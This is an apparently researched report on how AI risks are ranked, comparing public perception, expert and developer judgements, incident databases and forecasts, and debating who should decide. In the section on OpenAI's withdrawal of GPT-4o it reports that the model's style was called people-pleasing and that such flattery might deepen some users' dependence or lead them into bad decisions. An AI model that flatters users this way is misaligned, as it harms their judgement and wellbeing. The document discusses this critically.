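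The people who speak up may not be typical either. At Love Canal, the press heard a great deal from Gibbs and her fellow campaigners, while neighbours with doubts had good reason to keep quiet. Reddit posts come disproportionately from young American men. The most vocal people may still be right, but a developer who wants to know how common their view is should privately interview a random sample of those exposed.

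### What people mean by risk

A public ranking of hazards can differ from the death statistics without being mistaken. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews studies of what people mean when they call something risky. In these psychometric studies, participants rate many hazards for overall risk and for qualities such as how much dread they cause and how much control people have over them. Researchers then check which qualities go with high risk ratings.

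The answers show that lay people mean more by "risk" than the expected number of deaths. They also consider whether people chose to be exposed, whether the hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations, and whether those who bear the risk share in the benefits.

Nuclear power is the best-known example. In the questionnaires that Slovic and colleagues describe, its opponents dreaded it more than almost any other technology. Medical X-rays also expose people to radiation and carry similar risks, but people felt no such dread of them and often underestimated their dangers. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the association with nuclear weapons made reactors seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Patients also usually agree to an X-ray and benefit from it directly, while people who live near a reactor may have had no say in where it was built.

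The opponents' case combined factual claims with value judgements. Many expected a serious accident within their lifetime that would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. That forecast could be wrong, but experts at the time had no long accident record to test it against and themselves relied on models and judgement. The view that imposing a risk on people is worse than letting them choose it is a value judgement, which no accident record could refute.

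One way to tell mistaken judgements from those that only look mistaken is to give people the best available figures and ask again. Suppose a father ranks faked nudes above scams that empty savings accounts, then learns that the scams are far more common than he thought. If he changes his ranking, it was based on a factual mistake. If he accepts the figures but keeps his ranking because the girls in the pictures never chose to use the image generator and could do little to protect themselves, the developer should include that reason in the severity score and leave the likelihood estimate unchanged.

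Dread is harder to classify. It may reflect a considered view that a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate ones, or it may come from a frightening film. In the second case, giving extra weight to dreaded harms would build the availability effect into the severity scores. Choice and fairness are safer grounds for extra weight, because a developer can check whether the people exposed had a choice and who benefits. Slovic and colleagues thought it would take serious research to work out how much extra weight these two factors deserve.

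## How expert judgements go wrong

Experts' judgements about AI risk are hard to check, because the worst outcomes have never happened and nobody keeps good records of many others. Comparing experts' warnings with reported harms is a partial test. Rao and colleagues compared researchers' concerns with news reports of AI incidents, and also collected warnings from AI model developers.

### What developers warn about

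Developers publish AI models on a website called Hugging Face. Many attach a model card, a document that describes what the model does and what could go wrong. Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risk. An AI model, GPT-4o, extracted each warning and sorted it into one of the seven domains of the MIT Repository. It did the same for 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. To represent researchers' views, the team used the labels that the Repository's staff had already given to 967 risks.

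| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' warnings concerned the other two domains. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of warnings, compared with 27% of incidents, and failures of the AI system itself made up 37% of warnings, compared with 24% of incidents. A developer can find these problems, such as biased answers or texts too long for the model to process, by testing a model in isolation.

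Developers seem to have overlooked malicious use. The model card for one video generator warned that it "outputs realistic faces", which is true but does little to help anyone prevent harm. Scammers have used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, and a pupil can use realistic faces to humiliate a classmate. To foresee such harms, developers have to think about how other people might use the faces.

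The 4% reflects what the cards contain more than what developers believe. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risk, about 53,000 had only the blank template, and many of the others repeated text from another card. The figures miss any developer who worried about fraud but never filled in the template.

The evidence that researchers neglect malicious use is weaker. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Repository, it assigned 32 risks (about 3% of the total) to malicious use that the human staff had placed elsewhere. Because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents, this difference in labelling may explain part of the gap between 17% and 22%.

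### What incident databases miss

Researchers gave socioeconomic and environmental harm more than four times its share of incidents in the AI Incident Database. They may worry about it too much, but the database may also undercount it, because it relies on news reports and journalists usually need an event with a date and a victim. Gig workers may gradually lose bargaining power to an algorithm without any such event. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' emphasis "forward-looking", since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. That may be too generous, because the incident figures cannot show that the researchers are right.

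News coverage can be very misleading. The Oregon newspaper in the causes-of-death research reported many homicides and hardly any strokes, so anyone who built an incident database from it would have concluded that doctors were far too worried about strokes.

Rare catastrophes are also likely to be missing. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it does not happen in ten years is:

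0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

After a decade, an incident database would probably contain no examples of a rare disaster, even if one would kill a million people. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the recorded incidents, and disinformation and surveillance another 7%. Together these account for nearly all the recorded malicious use. Almost none of it involved cyberattacks or weapons, which the Delphi panel rated among the most severe risks. The panel may have been wrong, or the attacks it feared may not have happened yet.

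The database also counts every incident once, however serious it was. A warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll. The researchers' percentages instead count entries in published frameworks, and someone who lists environmental harm in a framework is not predicting how many incidents it will cause.

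If developers seldom mention a harm that keeps appearing in the news, they have probably missed something. The opposite mismatch is less informative, because when experts often mention a harm that seldom appears in the news, they may be wrong, or journalists may have no event to report.

### Motivated dismissal

Experts can also fall into motivated dismissal, which means discounting a risk because taking it seriously would threaten their work, income or identity. They can do this without lying. A chemist whose employer makes a solvent may need only one reading to accept a study that finds it safe, but search a study that finds it harmful until she spots a flaw. The flaw may be real, but she would have found flaws in the first study too if she had looked as hard.

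Toxicologists provide some of the best evidence that experts' judgements can vary with where they work. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises their survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology, published in full in 1992 under Neil's earlier surname, Kraus. Industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues in animal tests as a guide to human health, but less confident when a test showed that a chemical caused cancer. Only 22% of them agreed that such a chemical could be expected to cause cancer in humans, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government toxicologists.

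Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, put the same questions to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993. The table shows how many agreed with each statement:

| Employer | Animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict humans' | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 71.7% | 58.3% | 13.4 |
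| Government | 68.4% | 56.4% | 12.0 |
| Industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | 26.1 |

All three groups, including academics with no product to defend, trusted animal tests less when the result was cancer. Toxicologists may have good scientific reasons for some of that caution. Working in industry could help explain only why confidence fell about twice as far there. Each group had only 37 to 60 people, so the Canadian difference alone could be due to chance, but the American survey found a larger difference in the same direction.

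The Canadian survey also tested a more technical judgement. Participants read the results of four animal studies of a real chemical, identified only as "Chemical B", and rated the evidence of cancer in each. Only eight people gave the same four answers as the majority of the American government panel that had assessed the studies. Women and people who considered nuclear power stations a high risk to society tended to see more evidence of cancer. Views on nuclear power are irrelevant to tumours in rats, so a general attitude to risk may have influenced how people read the data. The influence was modest, as four factors, including these two, together explained about 16% of the variation in the ratings (a combined correlation of 0.40).

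*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, an article on disputes over risk, suggests that scientists' values affect their views most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Specialists asked to estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe are working at those limits.

### Physicists and biologists on nuclear waste

An expert's field, as well as their employer, may affect their judgement. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, surveyed several groups in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large nuclear facilities. Participants rated the risk of transporting nuclear waste from 1 (extreme) to 5 (none). On average, scientists saw less risk (3.00) than members of business associations (2.73), the general public (2.06) and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation (2.00).

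The scientists also differed among themselves. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same sample. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

Motivated dismissal could explain this, since a physicist has more to lose than a biologist if the public rejects nuclear power. But the two also know different things. The biologist has studied what radiation does to living cells, while the physicist or engineer knows more about containing it. Each may give most weight to the part of the problem they understand. A similar difference could arise over emotional dependence on companion chatbots if a developer consulted machine-learning researchers but not psychologists.

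### Why motive is hard to prove

Experts' existing views may affect where they choose to work. Lynn (1986) found that scientists in industry tended to be politically and socially more conservative than those in government and universities, even after allowing for age, sex, region, religion and family background. People who already think chemicals are mostly safe may be more willing to work for a company that makes them. The company would then employ many toxicologists who worry little about chemical risks, without having changed anyone's mind.

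Their work also gives them different knowledge. In the Canadian survey, toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing products and working with human subjects, while academics worked more with animals. *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, which defends the chemical industry's researchers, stresses their expert knowledge of their employers' products and distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias. The distinction is fair, because a financial interest is a reason to check someone's judgement but does not show that it is wrong.

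Other evidence makes the influence of money harder to dismiss. *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, a philosophical paper on bias in industry research, cites analyses of biomedical and chemical research which found that industry-funded studies were significantly more likely to reach results that suited the funder. Researchers can produce such results without inventing data, through how they design studies and interpret the findings. For example, the maker of a companion chatbot could run a two-week study that asks users whether they feel better. Many would truthfully say yes, but the study would end before users who were becoming dependent on the chatbot had stopped seeing their friends.

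Researchers could separate motive from knowledge by surveying the same experts before and after they change employers. They could also show company and university experts a study with identical methods, but tell half of each group that it found harm and the other half that it found none. If company experts criticised the methods more than university experts did, but only when told that the study found harm, superior knowledge of the subject would be a poor explanation for the difference.

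### Employer and sex among AI experts

The clearest AI figures come from Pew Research Center's survey of experts, which allows comparisons by employer and by sex:

| Share of experts who... | University | Company | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 63% | 36% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 75% | 80% | 81% | 64% |
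| are more excited than concerned about AI | 45% | 54% | 53% | 30% |

Experts at companies were slightly more optimistic on all three questions. The gap was much wider, at 21 points, when Pew asked whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Motivated dismissal could explain this pattern, because that question comes closest to asking company experts to judge their own employers. But they may also have seen safety work that outsiders have not. The survey compares employers only at one point in time and cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

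The differences between men and women were larger than those between employers on every question in the table. They also affect the headline results, because 74% of the experts were men and 21% were women. Overall, 56% expected a positive impact. Equal numbers of men and women would have brought that down to about 50%:

(63 + 36) / 2 = 49.5

Neither sex has been shown to be right. The women in the sample may work in different fields from the men or hold more junior posts. Pew reports the results by sex and by employer separately, so readers cannot compare men and women who do the same kind of work. Women may also have noticed problems that affect men less. Among the female experts, 27% thought that the people who design AI take women's perspectives into account well, compared with 50% of the male experts.

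The survey supports only limited conclusions about AI experts in general, because only 12% of the people on Pew's list completed it and Pew did not weight the answers, as no reliable figures exist for the make-up of the profession. Still, a panel made up mainly of men from technology companies is likely to be more optimistic than a mixed one, regardless of which is closer to the truth.

### Experts with reasons to worry

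Some experts have the opposite incentives. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and to answer a survey about them, as the organisers of the Delphi panel acknowledged. Once they are in the field, their grants and reputations may depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI-designed weapons would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is small.

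Specialists give extreme outcomes higher odds than trained forecasters do. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was roughly 3% among AI specialists, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

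The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is not comparable with either number. The panel's estimate covered only five years and counted a large enough financial loss as a catastrophe, while the tournament's question was about human extinction over most of a century.

The gap within the tournament is a fairer comparison, but it does not show which group was wrong. Specialists may have exaggerated the danger, or superforecasters may have known too little about AI to recognise it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections and economic figures, and their skill at these may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

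### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner. The tournament also asked whether an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more.

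An earlier exercise, organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in 2021, went wrong in the same direction. Forecasters predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. Company leaders have an interest in talking up their products, but they also know about unreleased models, so ignoring what they say could make a forecast of progress worse.

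These results are a reason to take experts seriously when they predict what AI will soon be able to do. They also weaken the case for relying on superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, if those estimates depended on slow progress. But both mathematics questions were about progress, and forecasting what a model can do is different from forecasting the harm it will cause. An expert could predict exactly when AI would be able to write convincing scam messages and still be wrong about how many people would lose money, because that also depends on banks, the police and the victims.

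Forecasts of catastrophe will be harder to score. The Delphi panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030. Suppose each chance was exactly 10%. If the risks were independent, the probability of reaching that date without any of the 18 catastrophes would be:

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

But if a single event would trigger all 18, that probability would be 0.9. Five years without any of them would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the panel in the first case and very weak evidence in the second. The estimates also assume that governments and companies take no new precautions, and if they do take some, nobody will know for certain what would have happened without them.

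Smaller forecasts would provide evidence sooner. A developer could ask its experts to predict how many cases of faked nudes made with its image generator it will confirm in the next three months, then compare their answers with the count. After a few rounds, it would know which experts tended to guess too high or too low on that kind of harm. It would still know little about how well they judge harms from weapons or the concentration of power.

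### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Experts can also go wrong by applying sound general knowledge to a place they do not know. The sociologist Brian Wynne described a well-known case in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), based on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, a hilly region of north-west England.

In May 1986, rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on the Cumbrian hills. Government scientists at first expected no serious problem. In June the government banned farmers in the affected area from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. It went on for years, and a few Cumbrian farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

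The scientists had assumed that the caesium would soon bind to the soil, where plants could not absorb it. That happens in clay soils, but the soil in the Cumbrian hills is acid and peaty. The caesium there stayed available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it.

They also misjudged how hill farming works. In one trial, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral, on the ground to see whether it would reduce contamination, and fenced sheep into the test plots. Farmers warned them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition if confined. The scientists went ahead, then abandoned the trial for much the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew that the valleys had too little grass for this and that overgrazing them would cause trouble later in the year.

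The farmers' knowledge would not have prevented every mistake. They knew that their land was unlike a lowland farm, but not how caesium behaves in peat, so the government needed scientists who had studied that soil. On fencing and grazing, however, the farmers were the experts, and the scientists could have avoided the failed trial by listening to them. The farmers and scientists disagreed about facts, so this was a different problem from expert paternalism, in which experts override people's views of what is good for them.

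The scientists' confidence did further damage. Farmers had planned their sales around a three-week ban, and when it was extended they had reason to doubt the next official prediction. A range of possible dates would have been less reassuring in June but more useful to farmers deciding when to sell their lambs.

AI developers can make the same kind of mistake when they use a system in a new place. Suppose a lender in Nairobi assesses borrowers from their phone records, using a model built on the assumption that each phone has one user. A woman who shares a phone with her brother could be refused a loan because of his missed payments. The developer's tests would not reveal the problem if the test data were based on the same assumption. The woman could tell the developer that families share phones, even if she doesn't know how the model works.

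## Who is entitled to decide which question

A woman in Nairobi can tell a lender that families share phones, but knowing this does not entitle her to decide how the lender assesses borrowers. She may still have a right to a say, because being wrongly refused a loan would hurt her family. Most arguments about who should rank risks come from American disputes over chemicals, waste and nuclear power, and people on both sides often confuse knowing something useful with having a right to decide.

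### The case for insulated experts

Breyer's main argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1995, first published in 1993) is that misdirected fear can cost lives. Zubler (1994) explains the circle in a review with the same title. The public overestimates some risks, and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. Because the science is uncertain, regulators' decisions then look arbitrary, so the public trusts regulators less and demands more action.

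Breyer compared how much different rules cost per life saved. A rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. At the aviation rate, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 people, if enough equally cheap measures existed. Some rules did more harm than good. One on sewage would have saved a life every five years, but it would also have encouraged incineration, causing two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten over the same five years.

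Breyer proposed that a small central group of civil servants, experienced in several agencies and protected from political pressure, set priorities across the government. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly recommended politically insulated experts who weigh costs against benefits in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

This argument is moral as well as economic. The people whom a better-spent budget would have saved are also affected by the decision, but nobody can identify them in advance and they will never organise a protest. A developer that moves its safety team to whichever harm was most recently in the news may be failing people like them.

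At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had argued in the book that people in a representative democracy already delegate their power to legislators, and that the public can more easily control a few published policy choices than many small ones. Zubler largely agrees, but objects to Breyer's remark that someone reading a drug label wants to know what to do, not how likely harm is. People take medicines for different purposes and accept different amounts of risk, so one instruction will not suit everyone.

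Breyer's comparison is most persuasive when the losses are all deaths. A developer can't use it to work out how many cases of a teenager being humiliated matter as much as one person losing their savings. A central group would have to choose a figure, and protecting its members from politicians would not make that figure correct.

### Fears that express values

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's book, objects that many public fears are not simply mistakes. It describes "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce one's view of a good society. For example, someone may fear companion chatbots partly because they do not want companies to sell friendship. Statistics showing that few users become dependent would not answer that objection. An agency that relied on the statistics alone might correct an error,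 but it would also ignore a view about how people should live.

In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered Sunstein's reply by arguing that worldviews influence experts' assessments too. In their view, a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public perceptions as faulty reasoning.

However, if people's values influence their factual beliefs, those values can also lead them to believe something false. The person who dislikes the sale of friendship may greatly overestimate how many users become dependent. A developer should take the objection seriously but still check the estimate.

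The public's values can also threaten the people most exposed to a harm. A majority that disapproved of homosexuality might rank chatbot advice about coming out among the serious dangers to children. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem when they say the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that expert analysis keeps the law out of divisive fights over whose vision of society it should endorse.

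### The argument from consent

A surgeon knows more than the patient but still needs permission to operate. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) applies this principle from medical ethics to industrial hazards and argues that "only those affected have the right to consent to the imposition of risk". She wants companies and residents to negotiate, with public money paying for the residents' own experts and lawyers. People without a conflict of interest would run the process, and neither side could bargain away minimum safety standards.

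Shrader-Frechette describes agreements that power plant owners negotiated in this way with residents in Tennessee, Washington and Wyoming. The agreements cost each company between $125,000 and $900,000 a year. The Wyoming agreement paid for mental health services, roads and law enforcement, among other things.

Consent requires information and a real alternative. After a fire spread toxic chemicals through a state office building in Binghamton, New York, officials reopened its contaminated garage because the town was short of parking. They withheld what they knew about the danger, so the drivers who used the garage had not consented to the risk. A farm worker who sprays dangerous pesticides because there is no other job has not meaningfully consented either. Shrader-Frechette doubts that free, informed consent is possible for half the world's population.

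She also considers the objection that a consent rule would make compulsory vaccination impossible. She answers that people lose the right to refuse when refusing endangers others.

A harder problem is that members of a community can disagree. If a town votes for a smelter because it needs the jobs, those who voted against it will breathe the same air. Shrader-Frechette leaves open who should negotiate and how to choose them. For a smelter, they can be roughly identified by where they live, but an image generator puts anyone whose photograph is online at risk. In practice, its developer could consult only representatives, who can speak for these people but cannot replace the individual permission that a surgeon gets from each patient.

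### The argument from knowledge

A separate reason to consult affected people is that experts will otherwise get things wrong. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) gives an example from Togo. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash payments. Researchers wanted to know what privacy risks this created for people in rural villages.

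The researchers began by asking villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. When they instead used pictures and stories to explain what the records contain, and asked how people would feel if a spouse, the village or the government saw theirs, the villagers had plenty to say. They worried about disclosure to people close to them, whereas privacy specialists had focused on surveillance, consent and the re-identification of anonymous data. A developer working only from the specialists' concerns might check whether a stranger could identify a woman from her records, but not whether her husband could see whom she had called.

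This argument supports a narrower claim than the argument from consent does. Once a lender has heard from 50 borrowers about shared phones, the next borrower may have nothing new to add, but she has as much right as the others to a say in the risks she bears. Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm refused her loan has that right too.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish between the two kinds of claim. They use "experience-based experts" for people such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who have specialist knowledge but no certificate. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone can be an expert, when such knowledge belongs to small groups. Scientists outside their own specialism count as ordinary citizens, so by this standard a professor of machine learning has no special authority on how image abuse affects its victims.

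The girl in the faked photograph is harder to classify, because she may have suffered the harm only once, whereas the farmers had years of practice. She might not meet Collins and Evans's standard, but Kahn and Kohli would count her as an "experiential expert", a term they use for people who are living an experience or are close to someone who is. The label matters less than which questions each person can answer. She can say what happened to her and how bad it was, while a youth worker who has supported dozens of such girls can say whether her experience was typical.

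### Being disbelieved

People can have relevant knowledge and not be believed. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, discusses a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley* in which Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her boyfriend. The boyfriend's father dismisses her with the words "there's female intuition, and then there are facts".

Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. The listener may miss the truth, and the speaker is wronged by being treated as less able to know things. The listener need not be malicious. Fricker allows that Marge's boyfriend's father may have meant to be kind.

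Disbelief is not always unjust, and Fricker accepts that listeners need rules of thumb about whom to trust. A developer has good reason to doubt a user's theory of why a filter failed, because users cannot see how it works. But discounting a girl's account of her distress on the assumption that teenage girls exaggerate would be prejudice. The developer could test for this by giving reviewers identical reports and randomly varying the writer's stated age and sex. If the severity ratings changed, prejudice would be a likely explanation.

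Correcting the prejudice would get the girl a fair hearing, but it would take a further argument, such as the one from consent, to show that she has a right to decide the company's priorities.

### Where facts and values mix

A popular compromise is to let experts settle questions of fact and affected people settle questions of value. This works well in some cases. For example, when faked nudes circulate at a school, investigators can count them, and the pupils depicted can say how bad it was.

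Someone has to define a harm before anyone can count it. Suppose specialists define dependence on a chatbot as more than four hours' use a day. A housebound woman who happily talks to one for five hours a day counts as dependent, while a man who has dropped all his friends but uses his for an hour does not. The resulting figure depends on a judgement about what is bad for people, even though it looks like a fact. Severity scales raise the same problem. The experts who designed the Delphi panel's scale limited which losses could count before anyone used it.

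Deciding how much evidence is enough also involves values. Shrader-Frechette distinguishes the risk of releasing something harmful from the risk of holding back something safe. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new chatbot feature increases self-harm. If a wrongful release would be four times as bad as a wrongful delay, the expected losses are:

release: 0.30 × 4 = 1.2

delay: 0.70 × 1 = 0.7

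Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is harmful. If releasing a harmful system would be much worse than delaying a safe one, the developer should delay. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is 0.3 from release and 0.7 from delay, so the developer should release. An expert who reports only that there is "no proven harm" makes this choice for everyone else, who could make it themselves if the expert reported the 30%.

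The compromise also fails because affected people know relevant facts, as the borrowers and the sheep farmers did. It therefore makes more sense to assign each question separately than to give all the facts to one group and all the values to another. Somebody still has to decide who answers which question, and Kahn and Kohli list "Who decides?" among their open questions.

### Two forms of expert paternalism

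Experts can override people's judgement of what is good or bad for them by dismissing a harm people report or by forbidding something they want.

Experts can correct a person's factual mistakes without overriding his judgement about his own life. If a man believes that his companion chatbot can contact him after the company shuts it down, an engineer can tell him that it cannot. But the engineer would be overriding the man's judgement by telling him that his grief is not real or does not matter.

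A developer can refuse a request without being paternalistic. Shrader-Frechette follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill in holding that people may take any risk whose consequences affect only themselves. A pupil who wants an unfiltered image generator is asking for something whose consequences fall on his classmates. The developer can refuse for their sake, regardless of what it thinks is good for him.

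### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a harder case because many of the people most attached to it were adults who wanted to keep using it themselves. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and removed it again on 13 February 2026.

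OpenAI gave no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although The Decoder describes the model's style as people-pleasing, and a model that flatters its users might well make some of them more dependent. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), published on 29 January, says that newer models had improved, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let the company focus on those most people use. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to software developers. This fits a business decision better than a judgement that the model was too dangerous to use, though a company could reasonably be more cautious about an app for the general public.

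The 0.1% is weak evidence about the harm. It amounts to 1,000 people for every million daily users, and it apparently counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. It also doesn't measure how much each person lost. OpenAI reported that subscribers wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It expected the loss to "feel frustrating for some users", a mild description. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reported that users expressed grief on Reddit, and Rowe and colleagues found posts that read like accounts of bereavement.

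OpenAI had no good basis for treating these users' loss as mere frustration, since the users were better placed to say how bad it was. It did not entirely dismiss them, however. It had restored the model once, said their feedback had shaped its successors, and gave about two weeks' notice of the final withdrawal.

By its own account, OpenAI did not withdraw the model for users' own good. Users' consent does not oblige a company to run a product forever, so their stronger complaint is about how OpenAI handled the change and how seriously it took their loss.

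If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, the question of paternalism would be harder. Mill's principle favours letting adults keep a model they value, but dependence can make a choice less free, much as poverty can. Still, if the company treated every wish to keep the model as a symptom of dependence, no user could persuade it otherwise. Researchers would need to check whether GPT-4o's users had become more isolated or unwell than similar people who used other models. Even if they had, the company should consider warnings or limits on use before removing the model from everyone.

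The users who protested could not speak for everyone affected. Someone who had made a bad decision because of the model's flattery might have been glad to see the model withdrawn, and would have had little reason to join a campaign to keep it.

### Children and future people

OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it wanted to treat "adults like adults", and that it had introduced software to predict which users are under 18. Children are a special case because they can describe a harm but cannot fully consent to a risk. The girl in the photograph can tell a developer how bad the experience was. The adults responsible for her welfare should decide whether her school adopts an AI system that puts her at risk, but they should hear from her first.

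Parents are imperfect representatives of their children. They may not know what happens on their child's phone, and a gay teenager may need privacy from them more than from anyone else. Young adults can help by describing what they wish someone had done a few years earlier.

Nobody can consult people who have not been born. Shrader-Frechette discusses a Californian woman injured before birth by DES, a drug her mother had taken. She could not identify the manufacturer, so the court held each major producer she sued liable in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that its product had not caused her injury. This ruling allowed for compensation, although no one could have asked her beforehand to accept the risk.

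Future people also depend on how analysts value distant losses. Shrader-Frechette writes that experts tend to discount hazards that are far away in space or time. An analyst who discounted future deaths by 5% a year would count 1,000 deaths a century from now as fewer than eight today:

1,000 / 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.6

The people who would die have no opportunity to object to the 5%.

### When nearly everyone is affected

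For most harms, researchers can try to find the people affected, but nobody has lived through an unprecedented catastrophe. Survivors of pandemics and wars have relevant knowledge, but they cannot say how likely an AI-designed pathogen is.

Anyone exposed to a risk counts as affected. A pathogen that spread around the world could kill people who had never used AI, so nearly everyone alive would be affected. Some people, such as those without access to a hospital, would be in more danger than others, but a developer could not identify a separate group of affected people to consult.

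The argument from knowledge therefore favours specialists in estimating how likely such a catastrophe is, but the argument from consent gives almost everyone a claim to help decide what chance of it is acceptable. Experts who are willing to take the risk cannot accept it for everyone else, just as the pupil cannot accept the risk of an unfiltered image generator for his classmates.

People may also reject the experts' way of deciding. Suppose a new AI model would save 2,000 lives through better medicine, but specialists guess that it has a one in 10,000 chance of killing ten million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so on average releasing the model saves lives. Someone who follows the "maximin" rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would refuse to release it. Shrader-Frechette argues that most laypeople favour this rule, and that it is often more reasonable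 than averaging when the probabilities are uncertain. But following it here would mean letting 2,000 people die to avoid a disaster that would probably never happen. Specialists can try to improve the estimate of one in 10,000, but their expertise does not entitle them to choose the rule for everyone else.

Billions of people cannot each have a veto, so any say they have must come through governments and other representatives. A decision by one country would still leave out most of those at risk. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's population.

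## Methods for combining the judgements

Representatives who decide for millions of people need a way to combine specialists' estimates with what affected people know and value. One option is to have both groups work through the problem together. The US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, recommended this in *Understanding Risk* (1996).

### Analysis with deliberation

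The council's committee described two ways of learning about a risk. In analysis, specialists answer factual questions with methods that others can repeat and check. In deliberation, people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade one another. The committee advised agencies to alternate between the two, so that discussion determines what specialists study and their findings inform the next discussion.

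Suppose a developer wants to know how many people its companion chatbot harms. It would first ask a group of users, their relatives and psychologists what to count as harm. The group might choose the loss of friendships. Analysts would then survey users and might find that most of the losses followed a bereavement. At its next meeting, the group could ask for a separate study of bereaved users.

Public consultations usually come after an agency has done most of the work, when a mistaken assumption may be hard to remove. The committee gave the example of farm workers, who know best how people apply a pesticide in practice and therefore how much of it reaches workers. Analysts who consult them only at the end may have to start again.

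Discussion can also add harms that the analysts left out. Assessments of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, covered health but neglected the local economy. They also ignored many residents' view that it was unfair to choose a state with no nuclear power plants. The committee wanted assessments to mention even outcomes that nobody can measure, because readers may assume that an omitted risk is zero. Readers could make that mistake with the Delphi panel's severity scale, which had no column for psychological harm.

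Taking part in a decision can make people more willing to accept it. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's operator wanted to release krypton gas that had collected inside the reactor building. Neighbours did not believe assurances that the risk was minor. According to the National Academies, Pennsylvania's governor consulted two environmental organisations that represented the opponents, and approved the release once both found the risk acceptable. Their agreement did not mean that every household nearby agreed.

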